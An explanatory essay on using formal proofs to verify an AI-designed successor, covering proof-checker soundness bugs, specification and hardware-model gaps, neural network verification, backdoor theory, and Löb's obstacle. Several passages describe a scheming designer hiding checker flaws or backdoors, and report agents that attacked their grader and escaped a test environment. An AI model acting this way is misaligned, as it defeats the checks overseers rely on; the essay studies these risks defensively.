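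Anthropic compares this with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. The comparison shows how much less human effort verification now takes, but the two results differ in strength. The seL4 team proved that its code did everything in a detailed specification of the system's behavior. Claude proved that 239 test programs, each using part of a library, would not crash under stated conditions, and it failed on some targets. A library could pass and still return wrong answers. Still, "does not crash or corrupt memory on any input" is similar in kind to the code claim. A designer could plausibly prove a claim of that kind about the software that runs its successor, perhaps after rewriting parts of it.

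Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof shows that a deployed system is safe. The proof itself does not establish any of them. The checker must be sound, the theory behind it must be consistent, the specification must express what people meant, and the model in the proof must match the real system.

### The checker must be sound

A checker is *sound* if it accepts only genuine proofs. An unsound checker may accept a proof of a contradiction, and since every statement follows from a contradiction, it could then accept a proof of anything, including that an unsafe program is safe. People and AI systems found several ways to sneak invalid proofs past checkers in the year after Kleppmann wrote, in December 2025, that a small, verified checker made this "virtually impossible".

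On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a flaw in its kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that a malicious program running alongside the kernel could use the flaw to make the kernel accept any theorem. Such a program already had cruder ways to do this. The flaw did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

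The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), released six days later, fixed a more serious flaw, a kernel bug found by Ramana Kumar that could be exploited even when the recipient used comparator. A separately written checker called nanoda did not share the bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. In 2026, two checkers did accept a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd.

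Kang and Kim report that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness flaws, which OpenAI had found by having AI systems attack the checker. An OpenAI agent used one of the flaws to derive a contradiction in two ways. AI-assisted searches in 2026 also found seven bugs in Rocq, the checker used for the 123-library result.

An honest prover is unlikely to hit one of these flaws by accident, so they cast little doubt on most existing proofs. They matter much more if the designer is scheming, because it might search for a flaw and keep it secret. Even a designer with no wish to deceive could learn to exploit flaws if its training rewarded it for every proof the checker accepted, since an exploit would earn the same reward as a real proof. According to Kang and Kim, the agents in the July breach first attacked the program that graded their exercises.

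One defence is to require several independent checkers to accept the same proof. Lean's developers have promised to invest in more of them. Each extra checker forces a dishonest producer to find another flaw and exploit it in the same proof. Kumar has demonstrated this with two checkers, and checkers written separately can also share mistakes. Still, running another checker takes far less work than finding another proof.

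Another option is to prove the checker itself correct. Someone then has to check that proof, but this moves the problem to one small program that many people use and can study for years, which is better than starting afresh with every design. Keeping the kernel short also helps, because people can read it.

Lean's developers can also repair flaws quickly, as the two July releases show. A proof is a file, so the successor's developers can recheck it whenever someone fixes the checker, and they lose little if they learn of a flaw before running the successor. If they learn of it later, the successor might already have done harm. After accepting the proof, they should therefore give other people and models time to attack the checker before they run the successor. This works best if the attackers are about as good at finding flaws as the designer.

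### The theory must be consistent

A proof checker applies the rules of a mathematical theory, and the theory is *consistent* if nobody can derive a contradiction from it. If the theory is inconsistent, even a sound checker would accept a proof that an unsafe program is safe.

Kang and Kim show that if a consistent theory proves that something never happens, that claim is true. Suppose a theory proves that a program never writes outside P, but on some input the program does so after 500 steps. The theory is strong enough for those 500 steps to be verified in it one by one, so it also proves that the forbidden write occurs. It then proves both a statement and its opposite, so it is inconsistent.

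Nobody can settle whether the theory is consistent from inside it, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent theory with a reasonable amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger theory might prove that the first is consistent, but then people would have to trust the stronger one.

This is the least worrying of the four conditions. The bugs in Lean were in a program that applied the theory, and they gave no sign of a contradiction in the theory itself. Mathematicians have studied the foundations for about a century, and every proof in the theory relies on the theory being consistent. A designer would gain more by slipping an extra assumption into its proof, which is why Necula and Lee have the recipient specify the permitted rules in the policy. Their prover sometimes got stuck until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic, and a recipient who accepted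 such additions without examining them could let in a false one. Developers should make the checker list every assumption a proof uses and reject any they have not approved.

### The specification must express what people meant

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something important. The array policy, for instance, permits a program that fills the array with wrong numbers or never stops running. "Never writes outside P" also allows the software to read secrets and send them over a network, unless the developers count sending as a kind of write.

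A verified program has already failed this way. The blog kirancodes.me describes lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib that ten AI agents built and proved correct on their own. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that testing with Claude then ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application's own code, but did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a denial-of-service flaw, a way to make the program stop working, which no specification had ruled out.

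A specification can also be trivially true. If its precondition can never hold, for example because it requires n to be both above and below zero, then every program has a valid proof, even the loop that writes one entry too many. Developers can look for this mistake by asking an AI to prove that a program they know to be unsafe is safe. A successful proof would show that the specification is broken.

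As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in getting the specification right. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had an AI write a formal version of some of the company's software, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They welcome this as a way to find bugs but argue that it does not establish that the code is correct, because someone still has to choose the right specification and model. Their company sells formal verification, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the lean-zip bugs support it.

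Sometimes software can write the specification. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that generated specifications for 1,276 translations into Lean without human judgement. It estimates that the verification alone would have taken about 2.5 person-years by hand. The tool could derive each specification from the original, because a correct translation has to match it. A successor has no original that is already known to be safe.

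The best reply to the specification problem is that people can read a specification even when they can't read the proof. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but the theorem fits in one: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A reviewer can feasibly check that the formal statement matches this sentence and that its definitions are the usual ones. The formal statement of the code claim is also feasible to check if P is a short list. The developers should write the specification themselves, or at least read every line of it, because a scheming designer could deliberately leave a gap in it.

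Short specifications can still mislead. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so a system could meet that specification and still let the thief in.

### The model must match the deployed system

Every proof about a program depends on a model of the machine that runs it. For example, a 64-bit processor that adds one to its largest number gets zero, so Necula and Lee had to include this wrap-around arithmetic in their logical rules. Rules based on ordinary arithmetic might have allowed a safety proof for a program that wrote to the wrong address on the real machine.

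The second lean-zip bug was a failure of this kind. It was in the Lean runtime, the support software that a compiled Lean program needs to run. The proofs were correct, but they assumed that the runtime worked, and nobody had proved anything about its code.

Kang and Kim trace the July breach to a similar mismatch. OpenAI had treated one component of its test environment as a channel for fetching software packages, but the deployed component could do more. Kang and Kim argue that a proof based on OpenAI's understanding of the system would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. Proofs about prime numbers don't have this problem, because primes have no deployed version that might differ from the definition.

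The proofs for the 123 libraries also depend on a model of the machine and its operating system. They cover programs that run one task at a time on RISC-V, a type of processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of Linux. Most servers use other processors, and many programs run several tasks at once. If a company compiled the same library for another processor, the machine instructions would be different, and the proof would not directly apply to them.

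Verification teams are closing some of these gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof of the full behaviour of a Linux program on x86, a far more common type of processor. The two firms believe it is the first such proof to be published. It covers the compiled program, including the standard library code it contains, so a compiler error cannot undermine the proof. For the code claim, developers should ask for a proof of this kind about the exact file they intend to run.

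They also need to know how much of the system the proof covers. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines a bug in a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Two companies had announced a project to verify all of the system's core components in Lean. Gunton explains that the work established strong security properties, but only for parts of the system. Someone who heard only that the system was "formally verified" could easily have assumed that the proofs covered more of it.

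When developers are unsure how the real system behaves, they can make the model more permissive. If they don't know whether a component can contact outside servers, the model should allow it, and the designer then has to prove that the system is safe even if the component does so. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of overestimate for world models in general. It works well for processors and networks, where the unknowns are limited, but badly for people. If the model lets operators react to a message in any way, then almost any message might lead to harm, and no useful successor could pass. If the model rules out the less likely reactions, the proof does not cover an operator who has one of them.

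## What can be proved about a neural network?

A proof about the software that runs a successor covers how the software does arithmetic, whatever the successor's trained weights are. The successor's messages to its operators depend mostly on those weights, so the training claim and the conduct claim need proofs about the weights. Researchers can already produce some of these proofs, but only for small networks or for narrow properties of larger ones.

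### Bounding every output at once

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A trained network is therefore as precisely defined as a program.

*Neural network verification* means proving that a network's output has some property for every input in a chosen region. A verification tool goes through the network one layer at a time and computes lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value that hold for every input in the region. If every output within the final bounds has the property, the property is proved for the whole region.

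Take a network with two inputs and two neurons. Its output y must never exceed 6.5 when x1 is between 2 and 3 and x2 is between 0 and 1.

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The sum x1 + x2 is at least 2 + 0 = 2 and at most 3 + 1 = 4. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 2 − 1 = 1 and at most 3 − 0 = 3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves both values unchanged. Adding the bounds shows that y is between 3 and 7, which doesn't rule out a value above 6.5.

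It can't, because x2 cancels out: y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2 × x1, which is between 4 and 6. No input gives both h1 = 4 and h2 = 3, because the first requires x2 = 1 and the second requires x2 = 0. The separate intervals for h1 and h2 don't include this constraint, so the bounds were too loose.

One remedy is to split the region. If x2 is between 0 and 0.5, h1 is at most 3.5 and h2 at most 3. If x2 is between 0.5 and 1, h1 is at most 4 and h2 at most 2.5. Either way y is at most 6.5, which proves the property.

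The looseness grows with depth. Suppose the sum and difference of h1 and h2 go into another pair of ReLU neurons, and the pattern repeats. After two layers, the true range of the first neuron is 2 wide and the computed interval is 4 wide. After four layers the widths are 4 and 14, and after six they are 8 and 41. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports the same effect in networks that recognise handwritten digits. Using intervals instead of a tighter method for part of a calculation barely moved the bounds in a two-layer network, but moved them by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and 792 in a six-layer one.

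The tighter method keeps each bound as a formula in the original inputs, so x2 would cancel in the example. But when a neuron's sum could be either positive or negative, no single straight-line formula fits, because ReLU bends at zero. The tool must either enclose the bend between two lines, which adds slack, or treat the positive and negative cases separately. Fifty such neurons could produce 2^50 cases, about a million billion. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and every known method that always reaches an answer takes exponential time in the worst case. A tool may therefore run out of time and return neither a proof nor a counterexample.

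### How large a network the tools can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, held in July. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The rate is high partly because people submit problems that tools have some hope of solving within the time limits.

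Most of the problems concern *robustness*, which means that a small change to an input must not change the network's answer. Others concern a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, or one that predicts settings for a power grid and must keep them within physical limits. The largest network classifies photographs and has 138 million weights. The properties for it cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

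Today's language models are *transformers*, which are harder to verify because their layers multiply computed values by one another. The contest's benchmark for image-recognising transformers used two networks that its proposers had deliberately made shallow and narrow. These had 68,000 and 76,000 weights, while a leading language model can have trillions. The tools had to show that an image's label stayed the same when each colour value changed by at most 1/255 of its range.

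In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved less, but about a larger network: GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million weights. They asked whether its *attention heads*, the parts that determine which words the model draws on at each point, keep their focus when the input changes slightly. Earlier researchers had identified two heads that detect a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues could certify that one head kept its focus on all 60 prompts they tested, but they could certify the other on only one prompt. The two heads had looked alike when people examined one input at a time.

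That experiment changed the numbers that represent the words by only a few per cent of what it would take to turn one word into another, so the result does not cover even a single substituted word. For results that span several layers, the researchers estimated part of the error by sampling and added a safety margin, which makes those results weaker than full proofs. They certified 41% of cases on GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, while a search for counterexamples suggested that up to 91% might be true.

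Anyone who relies on these results also has to trust the tool. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool that came fourth and one from the winner. The runner-up, vibecheck, had none. Its makers had Claude write it in two months. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check, as with proof-carrying code. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) describes one such checker, which researchers have proved correct, for a single verification tool. Many tools also reason about exact numbers, while real chips round them, so an output very close to a limit can fall on one side of it in the proof and on the other side on the chip.

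### Shorter proofs through understanding

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a network's weights produce its behaviour. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) used it to shorten proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Their networks were one-layer transformers that read a list of numbers and output the largest.

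The obvious way to prove that the network always picks the largest number in a list is to run it on every possible list. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64^4 lists, or about 16.8 million, and each extra number multiplies the work by 64. If someone discovers that the network works by giving the most attention to the largest number and then copying it, they can instead check that a larger number gets more attention than a smaller one, which involves only 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly. They also need to bound how much the rest of the network could interfere.

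Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding how a network works shortens proofs about it, and that a more accurate explanation of the mechanism gives a better bound. A wrong explanation gives a poor bound or none, so the method also tests explanations. This method would be useful when an AI knows more than its developers about the successor it designed. The AI could supply the explanation, much as the producer of a program supplies an invariant, and the developers would not need to trust the explanation.

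The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors. A real network never follows a tidy algorithm exactly, and its weights also produce small effects with no apparent pattern. These mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the worst direction at once, and the allowance compounds from one step to the next. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a one-layer network that lacked several standard parts of a language model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites later work, from 2024 and 2025, that uses the method, and recommends the method for grading explanations. Judging by public evidence, though, nobody has produced such a proof for a modern language model.

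### Estimates that stop short of proof

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing the worst case with the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, has pursued this idea for several years under the name *heuristic arguments*. A heuristic argument estimates a network's behaviour from its weights, treating quantities as unrelated unless someone has found a reason they are related.

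Suppose a network issues a forbidden command only when three particular neurons are active together, and each is active on one input in 1,000. If those rates are all anyone knows, a proof can show only that the command occurs on at most one input in 1,000, because the three might always be active together. Treating them as independent gives an estimate of one in a billion. Testing would need about three billion runs without the command to support a bound that low. But if all three neurons respond to the same secret phrase, that estimate is far too low, and someone has to find the connection and add it to the argument.

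Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that the approach can work in a simple setting. An MLP is a plain network in which every neuron takes input from all the neurons in the previous layer. They tracked the average, spread and finer statistics of the neurons' values from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, they estimated the average output more accurately than sampling for the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the event they were estimating became rarer, which is useful because rare failures matter most in a safety argument.

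Those networks had random weights, whereas training creates the connections that an assumption of independence misses. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find such structure and use it to correct an estimate. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director gives the group about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. The same essay points out that people can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple random mathematics problems, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

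Even if the method succeeds, developers would get an estimate with no guarantee. That estimate could be good enough for catching honest mistakes. But a scheming designer could try to build a successor whose dangerous connections are the ones the estimator misses, so the estimator would have to stay accurate even when the designer knows how it works.

### Hidden behaviour and the burden of proof

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, the maker of a network can hide behaviour in it that no efficient test will find. For some kinds of network, this holds even when the tester has the weights and the training data.

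So if developers examine a successor thoroughly and find no backdoor, its designer could still be either honest or scheming. As long as the theorem's assumptions hold, more testers or a cleverer test would not help. The burden of proof should therefore fall on the designer. It chooses the architecture and the training process, so it can pick ones that let it show that nothing is hidden, and developers can reject a successor that comes without such a demonstration. The theorem doesn't rule out such a demonstration, because it concerns networks whose maker wants to hide something.

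Developers can also restrict what the designer controls. One of the constructions works even if the designer has to use a prescribed training program and prescribed data, because the designer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Developers would defeat that construction by repeating the training with their own random numbers.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for backdoors that an attacker plants only through training labels, which tell the network how to respond to each input. For the backdoor to work, the training process must learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same process and learn the same rule. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights and found no backdoor that both worked reliably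 and resisted reconstruction.

The result assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers, but a careful schemer would leave none. It also excludes attackers who set the weights directly, control the randomness or craft the training inputs around a secret, and a designer might do all three. Developers can prevent the first two by running the training themselves, but a designer that writes training text can still do the third.

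ARC proposes watching the network as it trains. A finished network could be like a deliberately scrambled program, from which no efficient analysis can recover more than its visible behaviour. An observer who followed the weights from their random start might see each piece of structure form. ARC has not yet shown how to do this, but the idea gives developers a reason to demand a full record of the training run or to carry out the run themselves.

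### Networks designed for verification

If ordinary networks are too hard to verify, a designer could build one that is easier to verify. *Certified training* does this by training a network to have tight bounds as well as correct answers. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value classified 84% of small test photographs correctly, and a tool could prove for 66% that it would still be right after any such change. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. A company competing to build the most capable model would be reluctant to accept such a loss for robustness alone.

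Another option is to restrict what the network can compute. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) concerns programs in C-RASP, a small formal language whose programs correspond to transformers. A program in such a language can be learned from examples and still be simple enough for a tool to verify. It is unclear how much of a general-purpose model could be expressed this way. The same uncertainty applies to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to rewrite what a network has learned as ordinary code.

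Komendantskaya keeps the network but proves as little as possible about it. In her example, a network controls the brakes of a car following another. If the car is closing the gap at speed v and can slow down at a rate B, it needs a distance of v²/(2B) to avoid a collision. When v is 20 metres per second and B is 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. A verification tool proves only that the network brakes at a rate of at least B whenever the gap is greater than this distance. An ordinary proof about the motion of the cars then shows that a car starting with a large enough gap never collides.

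This works because the dangerous event can be defined by distance and speed, and the network has only two inputs. Developers could similarly surround a successor with verified code that blocks certain actions whatever the successor outputs. That would help restrict file access or spending, but the code can't block deceptive messages unless it can recognise them.

### Why nobody can yet specify honesty

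A first attempt to formalize the conduct claim might be: for every conversation and every statement q, if the successor takes q to be false, its message does not lead the operator to believe q. Anyone with the weights can compute the message, but nobody has an accepted way to compute what the successor takes to be false or what the operator will believe.

The specification also has to exclude cases where an operator may misread an accurate message. The usual way is to require that the successor intended the false belief, which adds a third undefined term. Replacing all three with "the successor never makes a false statement" avoids the undefined terms but describes a different property. It would count an honest mistake as deception, and it would permit a successor that ran 400 tests, saw 360 fail and reported only that 40 had passed.

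Developers could instead define a network's beliefs by measurement. They could train a *probe*, a small program that reads a network's internal activity, to recognise when the network represents a statement as false. But they can train it only on statements they know to be true or false, and they most need it for statements whose truth they don't know. A proof that the successor never contradicts the probe would cover only what the probe detects, so a designer could meet the proof's conditions by making the successor represent some things in a way the probe misses.

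The same gap appears in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) programme, which needs a mathematically defined score for a model's behaviour. The ARC essay describes this as the most neglected part of the agenda. It calls for a score that rewards a model for making the world better, as the user would eventually judge it, but not for manipulating that judgement. It treats distinguishing the two as an unsolved technical problem. ARC has also hoped to detect when a model's answer looks good for the wrong reasons, which might expose deception without a definition of belief, but the essay says nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture.

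For now, developers can only ask for proofs of narrower properties. One of the contest's benchmarks concerns chatbots that must disclose that they are not human. It uses a small network, with about 4,000 weights, that recognises when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. The tool must prove that the network recognises every point in a region around a known question and its paraphrases. Ordinary code could then answer the recognised questions with a fixed, true statement. The proof would cover one kind of lie, and only for wordings that fall within such a region.

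A broader property would compare two runs of the successor. For example, its answer to a factual question should stay the same when the conversation includes a notice that nobody will check the answer. Stating this property doesn't require a definition of belief, and the contest's new specification format can express comparisons between runs. But proving it for a large language model is far beyond current tools, and even with a proof, a schemer could rely on some other sign that nobody was checking.

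Proofs about the records of the successor's actions are more practical, because those records depend on the surrounding software. Developers could require a proof that the software logs every command before carrying it out and that the successor cannot alter the log. Operators could then check the successor's account of its actions against the log. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries suggest that such a proof is becoming feasible. The log would not help operators detect a message that lists every action correctly but gives a false reason for the actions.

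## Can a system prove that a better reasoner is safe?

A successor would keep reasoning after its release. It might make plans, update the software it runs on or design its own successor. A designer that reasons less well can't list those choices in advance, so it has to base its safety argument on how the successor makes them.

### Trusting choices that nobody can predict

People can argue that a better reasoner will serve a goal without predicting what it will do. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not predict its moves, since anyone who could would have played as well as it did. But *Vingean reflection* explains that they knew how it searched through possible lines of play, which gave them good reason to believe its moves would serve the aim of winning.

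Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied how an AI could reason in this way about its own future versions. They called the problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises their paper. MIRI is a nonprofit that did much of the early theoretical work on AI safety.

The paper starts from the premise that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The designer therefore has to prove a general statement, such as "every action the successor takes is safe", without knowing what the actions will be. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the best expected result, does not reflect this limit, so they study agents that reason about their successors with formal proofs. They doubt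 that real agents would act on proofs alone, but they consider proof the best available model of abstract reasoning.

### A machine that proves its own rewrites

Jürgen Schmidhuber described an agent of this kind in *Gödel Machines*, a technical report from 2003. A Gödel machine starts with ordinary problem-solving software, a quantity to maximise as its goal, and axioms that describe its hardware and its own code. Part of the code searches for a proof that some rewrite of the code would serve the goal. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite.

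Before it rewrites itself, the machine must also prove that it is not worth searching longer for a better rewrite. For this reason, Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) calls each rewrite globally optimal. It adds that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people will not find one either. That claim is too strong, because people can use axioms that the machine lacks. A rewrite is also optimal only for the machine's own goal, so a machine with a harmful goal would get better at pursuing it.

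The rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. If it replaces the searcher, the old searcher has to prove in advance that the new one's actions will turn out well, even though the new one will act on proofs that the old one has never seen. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* that the most natural way to prove this does not work.

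### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

Suppose the successor will update its own software. Let S(b) mean that running program b never leads to a write outside the permitted area P, either by b itself or by any later program that b installs. The successor installs b only after finding a proof of S(b) in a theory T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules. The designer also reasons in T. Writing □φ for "T proves φ", the designer's argument is:

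1. If the successor installs b, then □S(b).
2. If □S(b), then S(b).
3. Therefore, if the successor installs b, then S(b).

The designer can prove step 1 by examining the successor's code. Step 2 says only that T's safety proofs are correct, which anyone who uses T presumably believes. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory can prove "if this theory proves φ, then φ is true" only if it already proves φ. In symbols, with T ⊢ φ meaning that T proves φ:

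If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

This follows from Gödel's theorem that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Let U be T plus the assumption that φ is false. Then U proves that □φ is false, which means that T does not prove φ. If T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T cannot produce a contradiction, so U proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, U must then be inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T produces a contradiction, T proves φ.

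Step 2 has to hold for every program the successor might consider, including unsafe ones. Let u be the loop that writes one entry past the end of its array. If T proved step 2 for u, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove S(u), the statement that u is safe. But T can also prove that u is unsafe, because a proof can trace the loop's steps up to the forbidden write. T would then be inconsistent and useless for checking anything.

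A consistent T therefore can't prove step 2 for all programs. It can prove step 2 for a particular program only if it can prove directly that the program is safe. That doesn't help the designer, which needs a general argument because it can't examine programs the successor hasn't written yet. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to establish trust the Löbian obstacle.

### Three generations

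The designer could avoid the obstacle by using a stronger theory than its successor uses. Let T₀ be the original theory. T₁ is T₀ plus an axiom that T₀ is consistent, and T₂ is T₁ plus an axiom that T₁ is consistent.

A system that reasons in T₁ can prove step 2 for proofs in T₀. T₁'s extra axiom is that T₀ is consistent, and as Kang and Kim showed, a consistent theory never proves that a program is safe when it isn't. Likewise, a system that reasons in T₂ can prove step 2 for proofs in T₁.

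Suppose the first-generation designer reasons in T₂. This argument lets it approve a second-generation system that acts on proofs in T₁, but not one that acts on proofs in T₂. The second generation, reasoning in T₁, can approve a third that acts on proofs in T₀. The third cannot use the argument to approve a fourth that also relies on T₀, so the fourth would have to use a theory weaker than T₀.

Developers could start the designer with T₁₀₀ and get 100 handovers instead of two, but the number would still be fixed at the start. Each generation would also lose an axiom, even if it were faster and better at searching for proofs. Suppose a program looks for a contradiction in T₀ and writes outside P only if it finds one. The program is safe if T₀ is consistent. The second generation can use T₁ to prove that the program is safe, but the third, which is supposed to be the better reasoner, can't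 prove it in T₀.

The requirement covers the whole line of successors. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces it to a puzzle in which a program wins if it answers yes to chocolate and so does every program it accepts as a successor, every program those successors accept, and so on. The first program loses if any program in the line accepts a successor that doesn't answer yes to chocolate.

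The obstacle rules out one general argument, but like Turing's theorem, it doesn't rule out proofs about particular cases. A designer might find a proof about a particular successor that doesn't need step 2. Such a proof would be easier to find if the successor made only simple kinds of update.

### Settling for less than certainty

Löb's theorem applies to proof, which gives certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not hold for probabilities. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 2% chance that T proves S(b) even though b is unsafe. It is then 98% confident in step 2 for b. It can still believe that b has only a 10% chance of being safe, so confidence in T's proofs does not force it to accept b. The drawback is that the designer has this 2% doubt about each program, and small doubts can add up over many updates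 and handovers.

A system that reasons this way also needs beliefs about its own beliefs, which can produce further paradoxes. In 2013, Christiano and colleagues proposed a framework that avoids these paradoxes, but Demski and colleagues note that it is not computationally feasible.

*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The classic test of rational belief is that no bookmaker with the same knowledge can offer you a set of bets that you would accept and be certain to lose money on overall. This test assumes that you have worked out everything that follows from what you know. Logical induction requires only that no bookmaker can exploit your beliefs with a betting strategy that is short to describe and quick to compute.

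Demski and colleagues write that the resulting beliefs have many good properties, including some that concern reasoning about oneself. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done too little computation. Its beliefs may not yet be reliable when developers have to decide about a particular successor.

Recent work studies when an agent would choose to leave its successor unchanged. *Seeking Collaborators* defines a set of properties as *tiling* if a predecessor and successor that both have them will never make changes that remove them. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs of tiling for agents that follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

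The first theorem by Demski and colleagues is about an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation in one calculation. If rewriting itself would only change its later actions, the agent could have included those actions in its original plan, so it never has a reason to prefer the rewrite. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in one calculation, so no reasoner has to trust another.

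In a later theorem, the agent chooses one action at a time. It doesn't know what it will choose later, only that it will use the same decision rule. This is much closer to the designer's position, but the theorem needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also know or overestimate how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. A follow-up paper, which *understanding trust project update* calls an incremental improvement, drops the assumption that self-modifications always work as intended and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning.

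For developers, the larger limitation is that a property can tile without being good. A theorem showing that a goal persists would also help a scheming designer pass its hidden goal on to its successor. Demski and colleagues also hope to use such theorems to study when people can justifiably trust an AI, which they consider perhaps even more important than trust between AIs. They say the theorems are still far from offering significant practical advice.

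### A chain that works in practice

Another way around the obstacle, suggested in *Working through a small tiling result*, is for the designer to prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, rather than prove safety directly. In the argument above, the designer would stop at step 1 and leave step 2 to someone else. The post warns that this solution is brittle, but a similar idea already works in Milawa, a program that checks mathematical proofs and replaces its own checker with more powerful ones.

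*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a sequence of 11 checkers. Level 1 accepts only proofs that spell out every basic step, which makes them extremely long. Level 2 also accepts 26 shortcuts, such as going straight from "A or B" to "B or A". Later levels accept larger and larger shortcuts, and a single step at Level 11 can do the work of a series of automatic proof methods.

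Before Milawa switches to a new checker, the current checker must accept a proof of what Davis and Myreen call a fidelity claim. It states that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of φ, a fully detailed proof of φ exists that Level 1 would accept. Writing □₁φ for "Level 1 has a proof of φ", the claim is:

If the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then □₁φ.

To prove this for Level 2, they wrote a procedure for each shortcut that expands it into basic steps, and proved that the expansion always works. Level 1 had to check a proof of 1.7 gigabytes. The fidelity proofs for the higher levels would have been impractically large if written in Level 1 steps, so they wrote those proofs for the intermediate checkers.

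The fidelity claim ends in □₁φ, which means that φ has a Level 1 proof, not that φ is true, so Löb's theorem does not block it. Every level has the same theorems, and a higher level only makes them easier to prove, sometimes much easier. In one example, the Level 2 proof was about 300 times as large as the Level 11 proof and took almost nine hours to check, compared with less than three minutes for the Level 11 proof. An attempt to write out the Level 1 proof failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory.

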